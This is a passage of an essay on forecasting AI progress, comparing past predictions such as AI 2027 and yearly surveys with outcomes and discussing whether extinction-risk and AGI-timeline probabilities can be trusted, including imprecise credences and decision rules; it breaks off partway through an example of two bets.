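People who expected very rapid progress have made mistakes in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared the actual pace of progress on each quantity with the pace predicted in its own scenario. Averaged over categories, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those concerned computing power, which the group considers a less useful sign of where AI is heading.

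AI 2027 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast. Its annualized revenue exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

The accuracy of AI 2027's time horizon prediction depends on the version used. The graph published with the scenario showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. When tdo posted that August that GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, a commenter called it strong evidence against the graph and could not see how any model would reach eight times that length that year. No model did, and the record was still 1.5 hours the following April. The AI Futures Project later said that the graph contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed,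 but 1.04 times as fast as in a trajectory from the model behind the scenario.

That second grade will look worse at the end of 2026, when the same trajectory reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours at 40 hours a week. To match it, AI would have had to go from 3 hours 6 minutes in May to 120 hours in December, doubling about every six weeks. Events have come closer to other parts of the scenario. In it, AI makes AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. That looked well out of reach early in the year, but Lifland and his colleagues inferred a speedup of 1.7 times at Anthropic from METR's November assessment.

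Naam (2026) is a harsher critic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. Naam estimates the frontier of METR's trend on September 1 at 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The 26.7 hours is reconstructed from other benchmark scores and is probably too high, because METR's own November report found horizons of about that length at 50% success. With a rough guess of 5 hours at 80% success, the gap with OpenAI's figure would be 25-fold, which is still very large and supports Naam's main point that real work is messier than benchmark tasks.

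### Yearly surveys

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people took a survey about what AI would do by the end of 2025. They were mostly junior people with some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published the results with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, which ran the survey:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
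|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; a strong human solution scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

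The median forecasts for benchmarks were good, with errors in both directions, but the revenue forecasts were much too low. Many respondents doubled or tripled the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold over the year, so even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given too low a forecast, $19.2 billion.

Survey respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score of those medians is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much.

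Other yearly records are harder to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, made 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The predictions came without probabilities, so readers can't tell whether they were bold, which would make a 48% hit rate excellent, or safe, which would make it poor. In a survey by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, some people were 90% confident that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Carlini was surprised at how narrow this range was, and could not explain why the answer that fell within most people's ranges was lower for 2030 than for 2027.

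### From short-range skill to timelines

In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same on yearly questions as people who expected this later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be chance, so the scores don't help show whose timeline to trust.

Epoch AI gives a reason why good benchmark forecasts and early timelines need not go together. A person can have a late timeline because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they expect fast progress and think it means little for AGI. Take two people who both give AGI by 2035 a 20% chance. Carla thinks fast benchmark progress has a 20% chance, and would put AGI at 80% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Dev thinks fast progress has an 80% chance, and would put AGI at 21% if it happens and 16% if it doesn't:

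Carla: 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

Dev: 0.8 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.20

Suppose benchmark progress turns out to be fast. Dev gave this four times the probability that Carla did, so Dev has the better record. But Carla should now give AGI by 2035 an 80% chance and Dev only 21%, so anyone who followed the more accurate forecaster would end up with the later timeline. The result is a good test of their benchmark forecasts, but it gives almost no evidence about which of them is right about what benchmarks mean for AGI.

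The Violet Hour essay *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* sets out three conditions under which good short-range forecasting would justify trust in long-range forecasts:

- Forecasters are well calibrated on near-term questions.
- We understand which habits of thought make them well calibrated, and can see that these habits track whatever drives near-term events.
- We have reason to believe that similar forces drive the distant events.

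The essay compares this to expecting wet sidewalks after rain. We have often seen the two together, but we also know why rain wets sidewalks, so we can be confident about a street we have never visited.

Forecasts about wars, which the essay accepts, come closest to meeting the conditions. For AI forecasts, even calibration is doubtful, given the tournament's results on benchmarks and the Olympiad. It is also unclear what forecasting skill consists of. In the tournament, extending the current trend worked as well as anything people did, so part of the skill may be knowing that most things carry on as before. That would be useful for timelines as long as the trends hold, but many timelines predict that a trend will break, the early ones because AI speeds up its own development and the late ones because progress runs into an obstacle.

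There is also reason to doubt that similar forces are at work, because tasks with clear right answers are both the easiest for forecasters to score questions about and the easiest for AI companies to train models on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly when METR tried tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who has predicted coding benchmarks accurately for years has a record on the part of AI that is advancing fastest, but AGI also requires the parts that are advancing more slowly.

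The three conditions would seem too strict if people who forecast well one year ahead had usually forecast well ten years ahead too. We could then trust them without understanding their methods, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because they could see that it worked, before anyone knew how. Neither Muehlhauser's review of old long-range forecasts nor Open Philanthropy's own record offers much evidence of such a link. The Violet Hour essay accepts that crowds of forecasters do reasonably well over about one year, but calls the idea that their skill extends to longer periods and new subjects "a hope".

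The best-known success over a longer period is Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got nearly everything right. His mistakes included predicting that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, when both happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Scott Alexander made this judgment on his own blog while introducing a scenario he had just written with Kokotajlo. Many others also wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and people remember this post because it turned out well. It is still evidence in Kokotajlo's favor, because he published it in advance and in enough detail that events could have proved it wrong.

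The 2022 tournament can't yet show whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. The near-zero correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-term risk don't test this, because nobody knows the long-range answers. More of the tournament's questions will close in 2030, including ones about labor force participation and the software industry's share of the US economy. The Institute will then be able to check whether the people who did well over three years also did well over eight, though the results will come too late to help anyone who expects AGI before 2030.

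## Whether unprecedented events can be given probabilities

Some people think that forecasters without a long-range record should not offer long-range probabilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defended a limited version of this view in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They objected to governments acting on forecasters' probabilities that AI will wipe out humanity, but not to forecasting as an academic activity or to companies using forecasts for their own decisions.

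### The argument against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument begins with the principle that a state should not limit freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because nobody has to take the bet, but people have to obey laws. If a government stops companies from openly releasing AI models because it thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction, the companies can fairly ask where the 10% came from, and the government will need an answer from the forecaster.

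Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can convince a skeptic in only three ways: by counting past cases, by deriving the probability from a theory, or by pointing to a record of good judgment. They argue that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

Past cases are more useful for estimating an event's probability when they are more similar to it. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which data it uses, which is good enough for selling insurance. A country leaving the eurozone is a harder case, though Tetlock suggests comparing it with other failed negotiations or other withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will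 build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Even plentiful data on smaller disasters may not help in estimating the probability of an unprecedented one. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the death tolls followed a clear statistical pattern. Extrapolating that pattern to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism will cause extinction within 50 years. But the pattern held over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the extrapolation extends it by a further factor of about ten million. If the trend curves slightly downward over that further range, the true probability could be a thousand times lower.

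Theory can fill such a gap when the subject is physics. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how much rarer large ones are. Scientists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Narayanan and Kapoor mention attempts to use the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, but they consider the assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids.

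That leaves judgment, and people's judgments differ enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

The upper figure for the experts is at least 100 times the lower figure for the superforecasters, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. The answers also depend on how the Institute asks. When it asked college graduates for a percentage, their median for extinction by AI was 2%. It then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them for an answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times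 lower.

### Can a record show who is right about rare events?

A good enough record might justify trusting a forecaster who doesn't explain their forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the record has to be on similar questions. Someone's success at predicting elections is no reason to believe them when they announce that aliens will land within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a very long record would hardly reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. In their example, two forecasters, F and G, answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always knows and reports the true probability. G also knows it but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. They calculate that for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic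 score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

The numbers are so large because G's mistakes add so little to its expected Brier penalty. If an event has a true probability of 0.4% and G assigns it 1%, G's expected penalty is higher than F's by the squared difference, (0.01 − 0.004)², or 0.000036. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so G does exactly as well as F on the other 99.

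| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| G's average extra penalty on events below 1% | 0.0025 | 0.000033 |
| G's average extra penalty on all events | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |

Luck has a far larger effect than this. The penalty on a single forecast typically varies by about 0.3 in either direction, depending on whether the event happens. Averaging over N forecasts reduces this variation to about 0.3/√N. It shrinks to the size of G's extra penalty only when N is over a hundred million under the logarithmic score, or close to a trillion under the Brier score. A 95% chance of telling the forecasters apart requires several times as many forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor were only estimating orders of magnitude.

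The demonstration assumes that F and G forecast different sets of events, and most of the luck comes from this. If they answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on every event with a probability above 1%, and the luck on those questions would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule. About 1,000 of those would concern events below 1%, so a contest limited to such events could be that short.

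Large errors would show up even sooner. Suppose G says 1% about 300 unrelated events that each have a one in a million chance. Almost certainly none will happen, but if each had a 1% chance, the probability of none happening would be only 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimation of rare events "simply empirically undetectable". But someone would have to find hundreds of rare events similar enough to extinction by AI, and their point about elections and aliens suggests that nobody can.

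### Replies in defense of numbers

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that people who refuse to use percentages must use vaguer words instead. "Very unlikely" describes both humanity reaching Pluto by 2050 and humanity reaching the Andromeda galaxy by then, although the second would require overturning known physics. A speaker could invent more phrases to mark the difference, but listeners would have to guess what each one meant, whereas everyone already knows the percentage scale. Alexander also denies that percentages are falsely precise, because studies have found that when superforecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than 20%.

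Alexander adds that a good forecaster's number is useful even for a single event. Samotsvety might, for example, give a president a 17% chance of being impeached. Other good forecasters would give a similar number, and it would rise or fall sensibly with the news. An oil company that used such numbers in its decisions would do better than one that picked numbers at random. He sees no reason to deny that a number with these properties is the probability of the event.

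This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks unique events can't have probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with it and accept such probabilities in principle, but they deny that the existing estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are any good. Those estimates lack some of the properties Alexander lists, since good forecasters have not converged on a number and nobody can check whether the estimates are calibrated.

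Alexander discusses AI separately and grants that people should hold probabilities about it more lightly. But he says that someone who truly knew nothing would have to answer 50%, and that people who find this absurd must know something after all. The 50% depends on dividing the question into two possibilities, and ignorance alone can't justify that division. But he is right that people know things that bear on AI, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and they need some way to report what they conclude from them.

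Forecasters also object that people who refuse to give a number still make a judgment, but hide it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is a forecast. They also discuss Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times too high for that label, which implies that they would draw the line at around 0.015%. They take the episode to show how differently people understand the same number, but the misunderstanding came from the word "optimist", which Khan clarified by giving a number.

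Numbers also make it easier to hold people to account. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus's forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023, and by February 11 they had raised it to 70%. Russia invaded 13 days later. Anyone can score those forecasts, but a columnist who wrote that an invasion was "a real possibility" could have claimed to be right whether or not it happened.

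These replies do not remove the duty to give reasons. Even a clear, scoreable forecast of 10% is not an argument that a company should give up its business. Forecasters can help by publishing the evidence and reasoning behind their numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for this and praise the 2022 tournament for doing it.

Doubt about the numbers also doesn't settle what a government should do. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A reader commented that, given the uncertainty, policies should also be worthwhile if the risk is high. An article in Lawfare starts from similar uncertainty but recommends choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome, which it takes to mean regulating AI now. It too relies on a judgment of probability, because it cites a majority of experts who consider the risk substantial. Without some minimum probability,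 the same rule would justify precautions against any imaginable disaster.

### How much of the argument applies to timelines

Narayanan and Kapoor exempted AI milestones from part of their argument. They wrote that these are not unique or rare events, and that skill at predicting some of them is evidence of skill at predicting others. They were more worried that the milestones were defined vaguely or trivially. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but thought it meant little because the question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

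The difficulty of scoring forecasts of rare events hardly arises here, because few forecasters consider AGI by the middle of the century very unlikely. Suppose one forecaster gives each event in a series of unrelated events a 20% chance, another gives each a 60% chance, and 20% is correct. After about 11 events, the first forecaster has a 95% chance of having the better Brier score. But AGI can arrive only once, so the other questions needed to compare timeline forecasters have to be about lesser milestones.

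Disagreements about timing are also less extreme. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 differ by a factor of a little over four, not hundreds. In the surveys of AI researchers, asking for a probability instead of a year moved the median date from 2040 to 2057. This inconsistency is serious, but much smaller than the change from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

Forecasters' records on AI have also become informative since 2024, and they do not support all of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. Narayanan and Kapoor said that anyone who had to trust somebody's numbers for AI risk should trust forecasting experts over AI experts. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take 6 to 18 would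 have done fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor had also suspected that people who enter the field because they believe in AI's power would overestimate the danger. If that kind of selection affected the experts' forecasts of capabilities, it did not make them too high, but this is only weak evidence about whether their estimates of extinction risk are too high.

Timelines also have measurable precursors. METR's November finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress counted heavily against the AI Futures Project's model less than three months after its forecasters had used it. Few findings could count against an estimate of extinction so quickly. The measurement is rough, though. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*,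 points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Tadepalli thinks part of the acceleration probably came from more computing power for experiments.

People will also be able to check some timeline forecasts soon. By January 2028 they can check what Lifland and his colleagues forecast about Top-Expert-Dominating AI, if they agree on what counts as such a system. Forecasts of AGI in the 2040s offer no such early test.

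The rest of the argument applies to timelines almost unchanged. The technologies that Davidson compared with AGI were weak precedents, and Cotra's model depends on the assumptions about the brain that Narayanan and Kapoor criticized. A government that restricted AI because it expected AGI by 2030 would owe people an explanation of that date. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask for less justification if the government used the forecast only to prepare for economic disruption, because being wrong would do less harm.

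How much to trust a forecast date also depends on the milestone. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI's technical abilities are more predictable than its effects on society. They call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 post "eerily accurate", but say that the social ones were not even in the right direction overall. If they are right, a forecast of when AI will be able to do a scientist's work deserves more trust than a forecast of when AI will double the rate of scientific progress.

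### Narayanan and Kapoor in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made long-range forecasts of their own. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy. They wrote that they had "not tried to quantify probabilities", though they did try to make testable predictions. They also wrote that they were describing what they saw as the median outcome. If they meant this literally, they gave a roughly 50% chance to a faster transformation than the one they described.

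Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a nonprofit research organization, on November 10 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly with long, open-ended projects. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced.

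The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI whatever form it takes, should become central to managing the risks. This approach requires less confidence in any particular date, but it still requires governments to spend money before the harm occurs, which the paper acknowledges they have so far been reluctant to do.

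### When the possibilities themselves are unclear

A person may also not understand the possibilities well enough to divide probability among them. The Violet Hour illustrates this in *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* with a poker player who doesn't know the rules. The standard arguments for obeying the rules of probability concern someone who already has a complete list of the ways the world could be and only has to find out which one is correct. Real people have limited time and must choose between improving the list and improving the probabilities they assign.

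The essay borrows an example from the AI researcher Nate Soares, in which someone has 15 bits of evidence that Mars is in the east and 14 bits that it is in the west. Each bit doubles the odds, so 15 bits favor the east by 32,768 to 1 and 14 bits favor the west by 16,384 to 1. Bayes' rule combines these into odds of 2 to 1 for the east. But anyone with such strong evidence for both positions should wonder whether Mars moves.

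Forecasters of AGI may be in a similar position. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, while METR found it worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster could weigh these facts and say "50% by 2030", but could also ask whether matching people at all cognitive work is a single event or many events that may be decades apart.

The essay draws another warning from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which took down the Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker. The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that people associated with the fund could predict existential risks, since hardly any of them had seen the danger to the fund itself. Alexander parodied this argument by imagining a climatologist who loses credibility because he didn't predict that he would be shot and wounded. The essay answers that climatologists apply detailed models to a narrow subject,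 while effective altruists claim to compare risks of every kind. Missing one collapse is still weak evidence about how well they forecast AI timelines, which are a narrower subject, although AGI forecasters have nothing as reliable as a climate model.

Unlike the poker game, an AGI timeline has a complete list of outcomes, because AGI, once clearly defined, must arrive in some year or never. But a forecaster may still have missed a way for AGI to arrive, or an obstacle to it. Suppose you are 75% confident that one of the accounts you have considered is right, and on those accounts AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2035. They contribute 30 percentage points to your credence. The other 25% of your confidence covers possibilities you haven't thought of, so your total could be anywhere from 30%, if AGI never arrives by 2035 in those cases, to 55%, if it always does. Someone who reports 40%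 is assuming that AGI is as likely to arrive by 2035, on average, under the possibilities they have missed as under the ones they have considered.

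## Uncertainty about the number itself

Suppose one person is 50% confident that a fair coin will land heads, and another is 50% confident that AGI will arrive by 2040. Nothing the first person could read before the toss should change their number, but the second might go up to 60% after reading METR's next report, or down to 35% after spending an afternoon on the subject.

The coin credence is more resilient than the AGI credence. According to the EA Forum's *Credal resilience*, a credence is more resilient the less its holder expects it to change in response to new evidence. On average, the squared changes in each credence should add up to the same total by the time it settles. But the coin credence changes all at once when the coin lands, while the AGI credence probably changes in many steps over several years. A claim about resilience therefore has to specify what evidence, or how much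 thought, might change the number.

A credence is more resilient when it rests on more evidence, even if the balance of that evidence is the same. If you have watched 100 tosses of one coin, 50 of which landed heads, and no tosses of another, Laplace's rule gives both a 50% chance of heads. If each then lands heads once, your credence in heads on the next toss rises to 52/103, or 50.5%, for the first coin and to 2/3 for the second.

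### Stating the number and how far it might move

Gregory Lewis thinks that people who are very unsure should still give their exact best guess, along with some indication of its resilience. They might say 0.37 and add that another hour's thought could change it by a factor of 2, to 0.74 or 0.185. If those are the only two possibilities, halving has to be twice as likely as doubling, because today's credence should be the average of tomorrow's.

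Most people would express uncertainty about a credence of 40% by saying "roughly 40%". Lewis objects that "roughly" could mean within two points or within twenty, and that rounding loses information. Rounding a 12% chance of a famine in South Sudan this year to 10%, for example, lowers it by a sixth, along with anything you calculate by multiplying by it. Rounding to the nearest 10% made superforecasters' Brier scores significantly worse. It didn't detectably harm other forecasters' scores, but Lewis suspects the harm was too small to show up. This is plausible, because such rounding adds only about 0.0008 to a calibrated forecaster's average Brier score. For the same reason, rounding a single forecast usually makes little difference to its expected score.

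Nobody will ever be able to look up the correct 2026 probability of AGI by 2040. Lewis therefore suggests estimating how far your number is from a better forecast, such as your own after five more hours of work or the median of a group of superforecasters. You can check this estimate soon. If you say that five more hours would typically move your credence by 6 points, you can spend five more hours on each of several questions and see how far your credences move.

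One reader replied that a man in a pub who hears "a 12.4% chance of famine" will take the speaker for an expert, since most people wouldn't be so exact without good information. Lewis answers that the speaker should tell the man how much the number might change. He adds that listeners will fix on whatever number they hear, so it might as well be the more accurate one. But people who repeat a forecast often leave out the qualification. It seems sensible to keep the exact figure for calculations and for people who will see the whole statement, and to round it for everyone else, unless rounding could change a decision.

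### A probability distribution over probabilities

A second-order probability is a probability about a probability. titotal illustrates the idea with a friend's coin, which may be weighted toward heads or tails by any amount. You watch it land heads three times and want the probability of heads on the next toss. Call the coin's chance of heads b, and suppose you start by treating every value of b from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A coin with chance b lands heads three times in a row with probability b³, so after the three tosses each value of b has a weight proportional to b³. The probability of another head is the weighted average of b:

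∫ b × b³ db / ∫ b³ db = (1/5) / (1/4) = 80%

For a single bet on the next toss, only this average matters. A ticket that pays $100 on heads is worth $80 to you, just as it is to someone who knows the coin has an 80% chance of heads. The rest of the distribution matters once you can learn from the tosses. If the next toss is tails, your credence in heads drops to 67%, while the other person's stays at 80%. The distribution also matters for bets on several tosses. You should give two heads in a row a 67% chance, compared with the other person's 64%, because a first head would raise your credence in a second.

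AGI has no bias like a coin's, but a person can divide their confidence among several views of how AI works. In titotal's example, Harriet is estimating the risk that AI destroys humanity. She gives 5% to a view on which AI will almost certainly do so, 70% to a view on which the risk is 1%, and 25% to a view on which the risk is negligible. Her overall credence is 5.7%, and about 5 points of that come from the first view. If she learns that the first view is wrong, her credence falls to about 0.7%. Someone who reached 5.7% from a different set of views might not change their credence after learning the same thing.

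Some philosophers deny that there is a "true" probability of AGI to be uncertain about. They can still interpret second-order probabilities as forecasts of what they would think if they knew much more.

### The humble cosmologist

titotal thinks that averaging can go badly wrong, and tells a story about it. A journalist asks a cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. The cosmologist says he has no idea. Pressed for something more, he says that the probability is above 1 in 10^100 but that he doesn't know its order of magnitude. He gives a 1% chance to its being between 10^-100 and 10^-99, a 1% chance to its being between 10^-99 and 10^-98, and so on up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%. A few days later he reads in the newspaper that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

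The journalist has averaged correctly. If the cosmologist spreads his confidence evenly within each band on the same logarithmic scale, the average probability in the top band is about 39%. He gives that band a 1% chance, so it contributes 0.39% to the overall average. The other 99 bands together add 0.04%, for a total of 0.43%, or 1 in 230. The cosmologist objects that his median was 10^-50.

To show what acting on the average would mean, titotal imagines a machine that would make us permanently safe from shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. With a 1 in 230 risk of shutdown, the cosmologist should switch it on, but titotal would refuse. Astronomers put the risk of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at around one in a million this century. The cosmologist's figures make shutdown thousands of times more likely than that, although there is no hard evidence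 for it. titotal tentatively concludes that reducing an opinion to a single number favors dangers that nobody can disprove.

Other people blame the cosmologist's prior. He meant its lower limit of 10^-100 to express ignorance, but the average would have been 4.3% if he had stopped at 10^-10, and 0.043% if he had gone down to 10^-1,000. The average of a distribution meant to represent ignorance shouldn't depend so heavily on where he happened to stop.

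The second diagnosis seems right about the number. Someone who gives a 1% chance to a probability of at least 10% is committed to an overall credence of at least 0.1%, whatever they think about the other bands. If that is absurdly high, the 1% was too high. The median is no substitute for the overall credence, because it would still be 10^-50 if the top band meant certain doom. But titotal has a good point about the headline. Readers would have known from "Cosmologist gives 1% to the view that shutdown is a serious danger" that the next step was to find out whether that view deserved 1%.

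Forecasts of AI timelines can go wrong in the same way. Cotra's estimates of the computation needed for transformative AI ranged from about 10^24 operations to 10^41. Suppose a person spreads their confidence evenly over those 17 powers of ten and expects developers to be able to afford 10^30 operations by 2036. They would put the chance that this is enough at 6/17, or 35%. If they had allowed for requirements as high as 10^50, they would have said 6/26, or 23%, without any new evidence.

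### Credences without a single value

Some philosophers conclude that a person in this position shouldn't have a single credence, because they think the evidence sometimes supports a set of probabilities, which they call an imprecise credence. They don't deny that unprecedented events have usable probabilities.

A person's credence in AGI by 2035 might be a range from 10% to 60%. If between 10 and 60 of the balls in an urn of 100 are red, this person can't say whether AGI by 2035 is more likely than drawing a red ball, less likely, or equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this state of mind to a committee in which every member has a precise opinion. Each member updates by Bayes' rule, so evidence three times as probable if AGI arrives by 2035 as if it doesn't would move the range to between 25% and 82%.

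A person who says "30 to 50%" usually means that they would probably end up somewhere in that range if they thought about it for longer. The range describes how resilient their credence is, and the credence itself could currently be exactly 37%.

Joyce, who defended the rules of probability by appealing to accuracy, also thinks that unspecific evidence calls for imprecise credences. The best-known example comes from an opponent of this view. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger on the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54% or 18%, seems wrong, and thinking faster wouldn't help because the evidence is too unspecific.

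People's choices also suggest that they treat unclear evidence differently from clear evidence. In an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think blue is less likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single credence in blue fits both choices, but a range from 0 to 2/3 can if the person also dislikes unclear odds. Resilience explains why someone would learn more from a draw of blue or yellow, but not why they should avoid betting on either one. A defender of precise credences can answer that these people are making a mistake, or that they suspect whoever filled the urn of trying to cheat them.

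Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the case for imprecision to AI. He argues that an intuition is only as reliable as the process that produced it. Forecasters have had years of election results to correct their intuitions about elections, but almost no results on AGI itself. AGI is also unusually complex, so he sees no reason to think that their intuitions about it are finely accurate. He thinks the range of probabilities should be wider for events with less precedent. He accepts that good forecasters' precise numbers have done better than chance, but replies that this supports only the degree of precision tested, and only on the kinds of questions they answered.

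One objection is that the ends of the range are just as arbitrary as a single number, since 10% to 60% could as easily be 12% to 57%. DiGiovanni admits that they are somewhat arbitrary, but thinks that stating two rough limits commits a forecaster to less than stating one exact value. He also rejects taking the middle of the range, because there is more than one way to define it. Halfway between 10% and 60% is 35%, but halfway between the corresponding odds is 29%, on a scale where each doubling of the odds is the same distance. The choice of midpoint therefore needs a reason, but this example doesn't show that the choice matters much, since 29% and 35% are far closer to each other than either is to the ends of the range.

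### One choice under four rules

Carr (2019) notes that philosophers have elegant and well-understood theories of how precise credences should guide preferences. A person with a single credence can pick the option with the highest expected value, but a person with a set needs another rule. Suppose an organization has to choose one of three projects, and its credence in AGI by 2035 runs from 10% to 60%:

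| Project | Value if AGI arrives by 2035 | Value if it does not | Expected value at 10% | At 35% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning | 100 | 0 | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| Training students | 0 | 50 | 45 | 32.5 | 20 |
| General research | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With a precise credence of 35%, the organization should choose emergency planning. Here are three rules it could use with the whole range:

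- Maximality rules out a project only if some other project has a higher expected value at every credence in the range. No project here beats another throughout, so all three remain acceptable.
- A rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, leaving aside some further conditions, keeps every project that is best at some credence in the range. Training is best below one third and emergency planning above it. General research is never best, so it drops out.
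- A cautious rule compares the lowest expected value of each project. These are 10 for emergency planning, 20 for training and 30 for general research, so the organization should choose general research, which no precise credence would recommend.

Under maximality, the projects are unranked, which is different from being tied. Suppose a donor added one point to the value of training in every outcome. Someone with a credence of exactly one third, who had thought training and emergency planning equally good, should now choose training. The organization with the range of credences would still be unable to rank the two. DiGiovanni favors maximality as a starting point and would choose among the remaining options on other grounds, such as moral duties that don't depend on forecasts of the far future.

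### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule of this kind is acceptable for a perfectly rational person. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%, and you care only about money and value every dollar equally. Someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other, and tells you about both in advance:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
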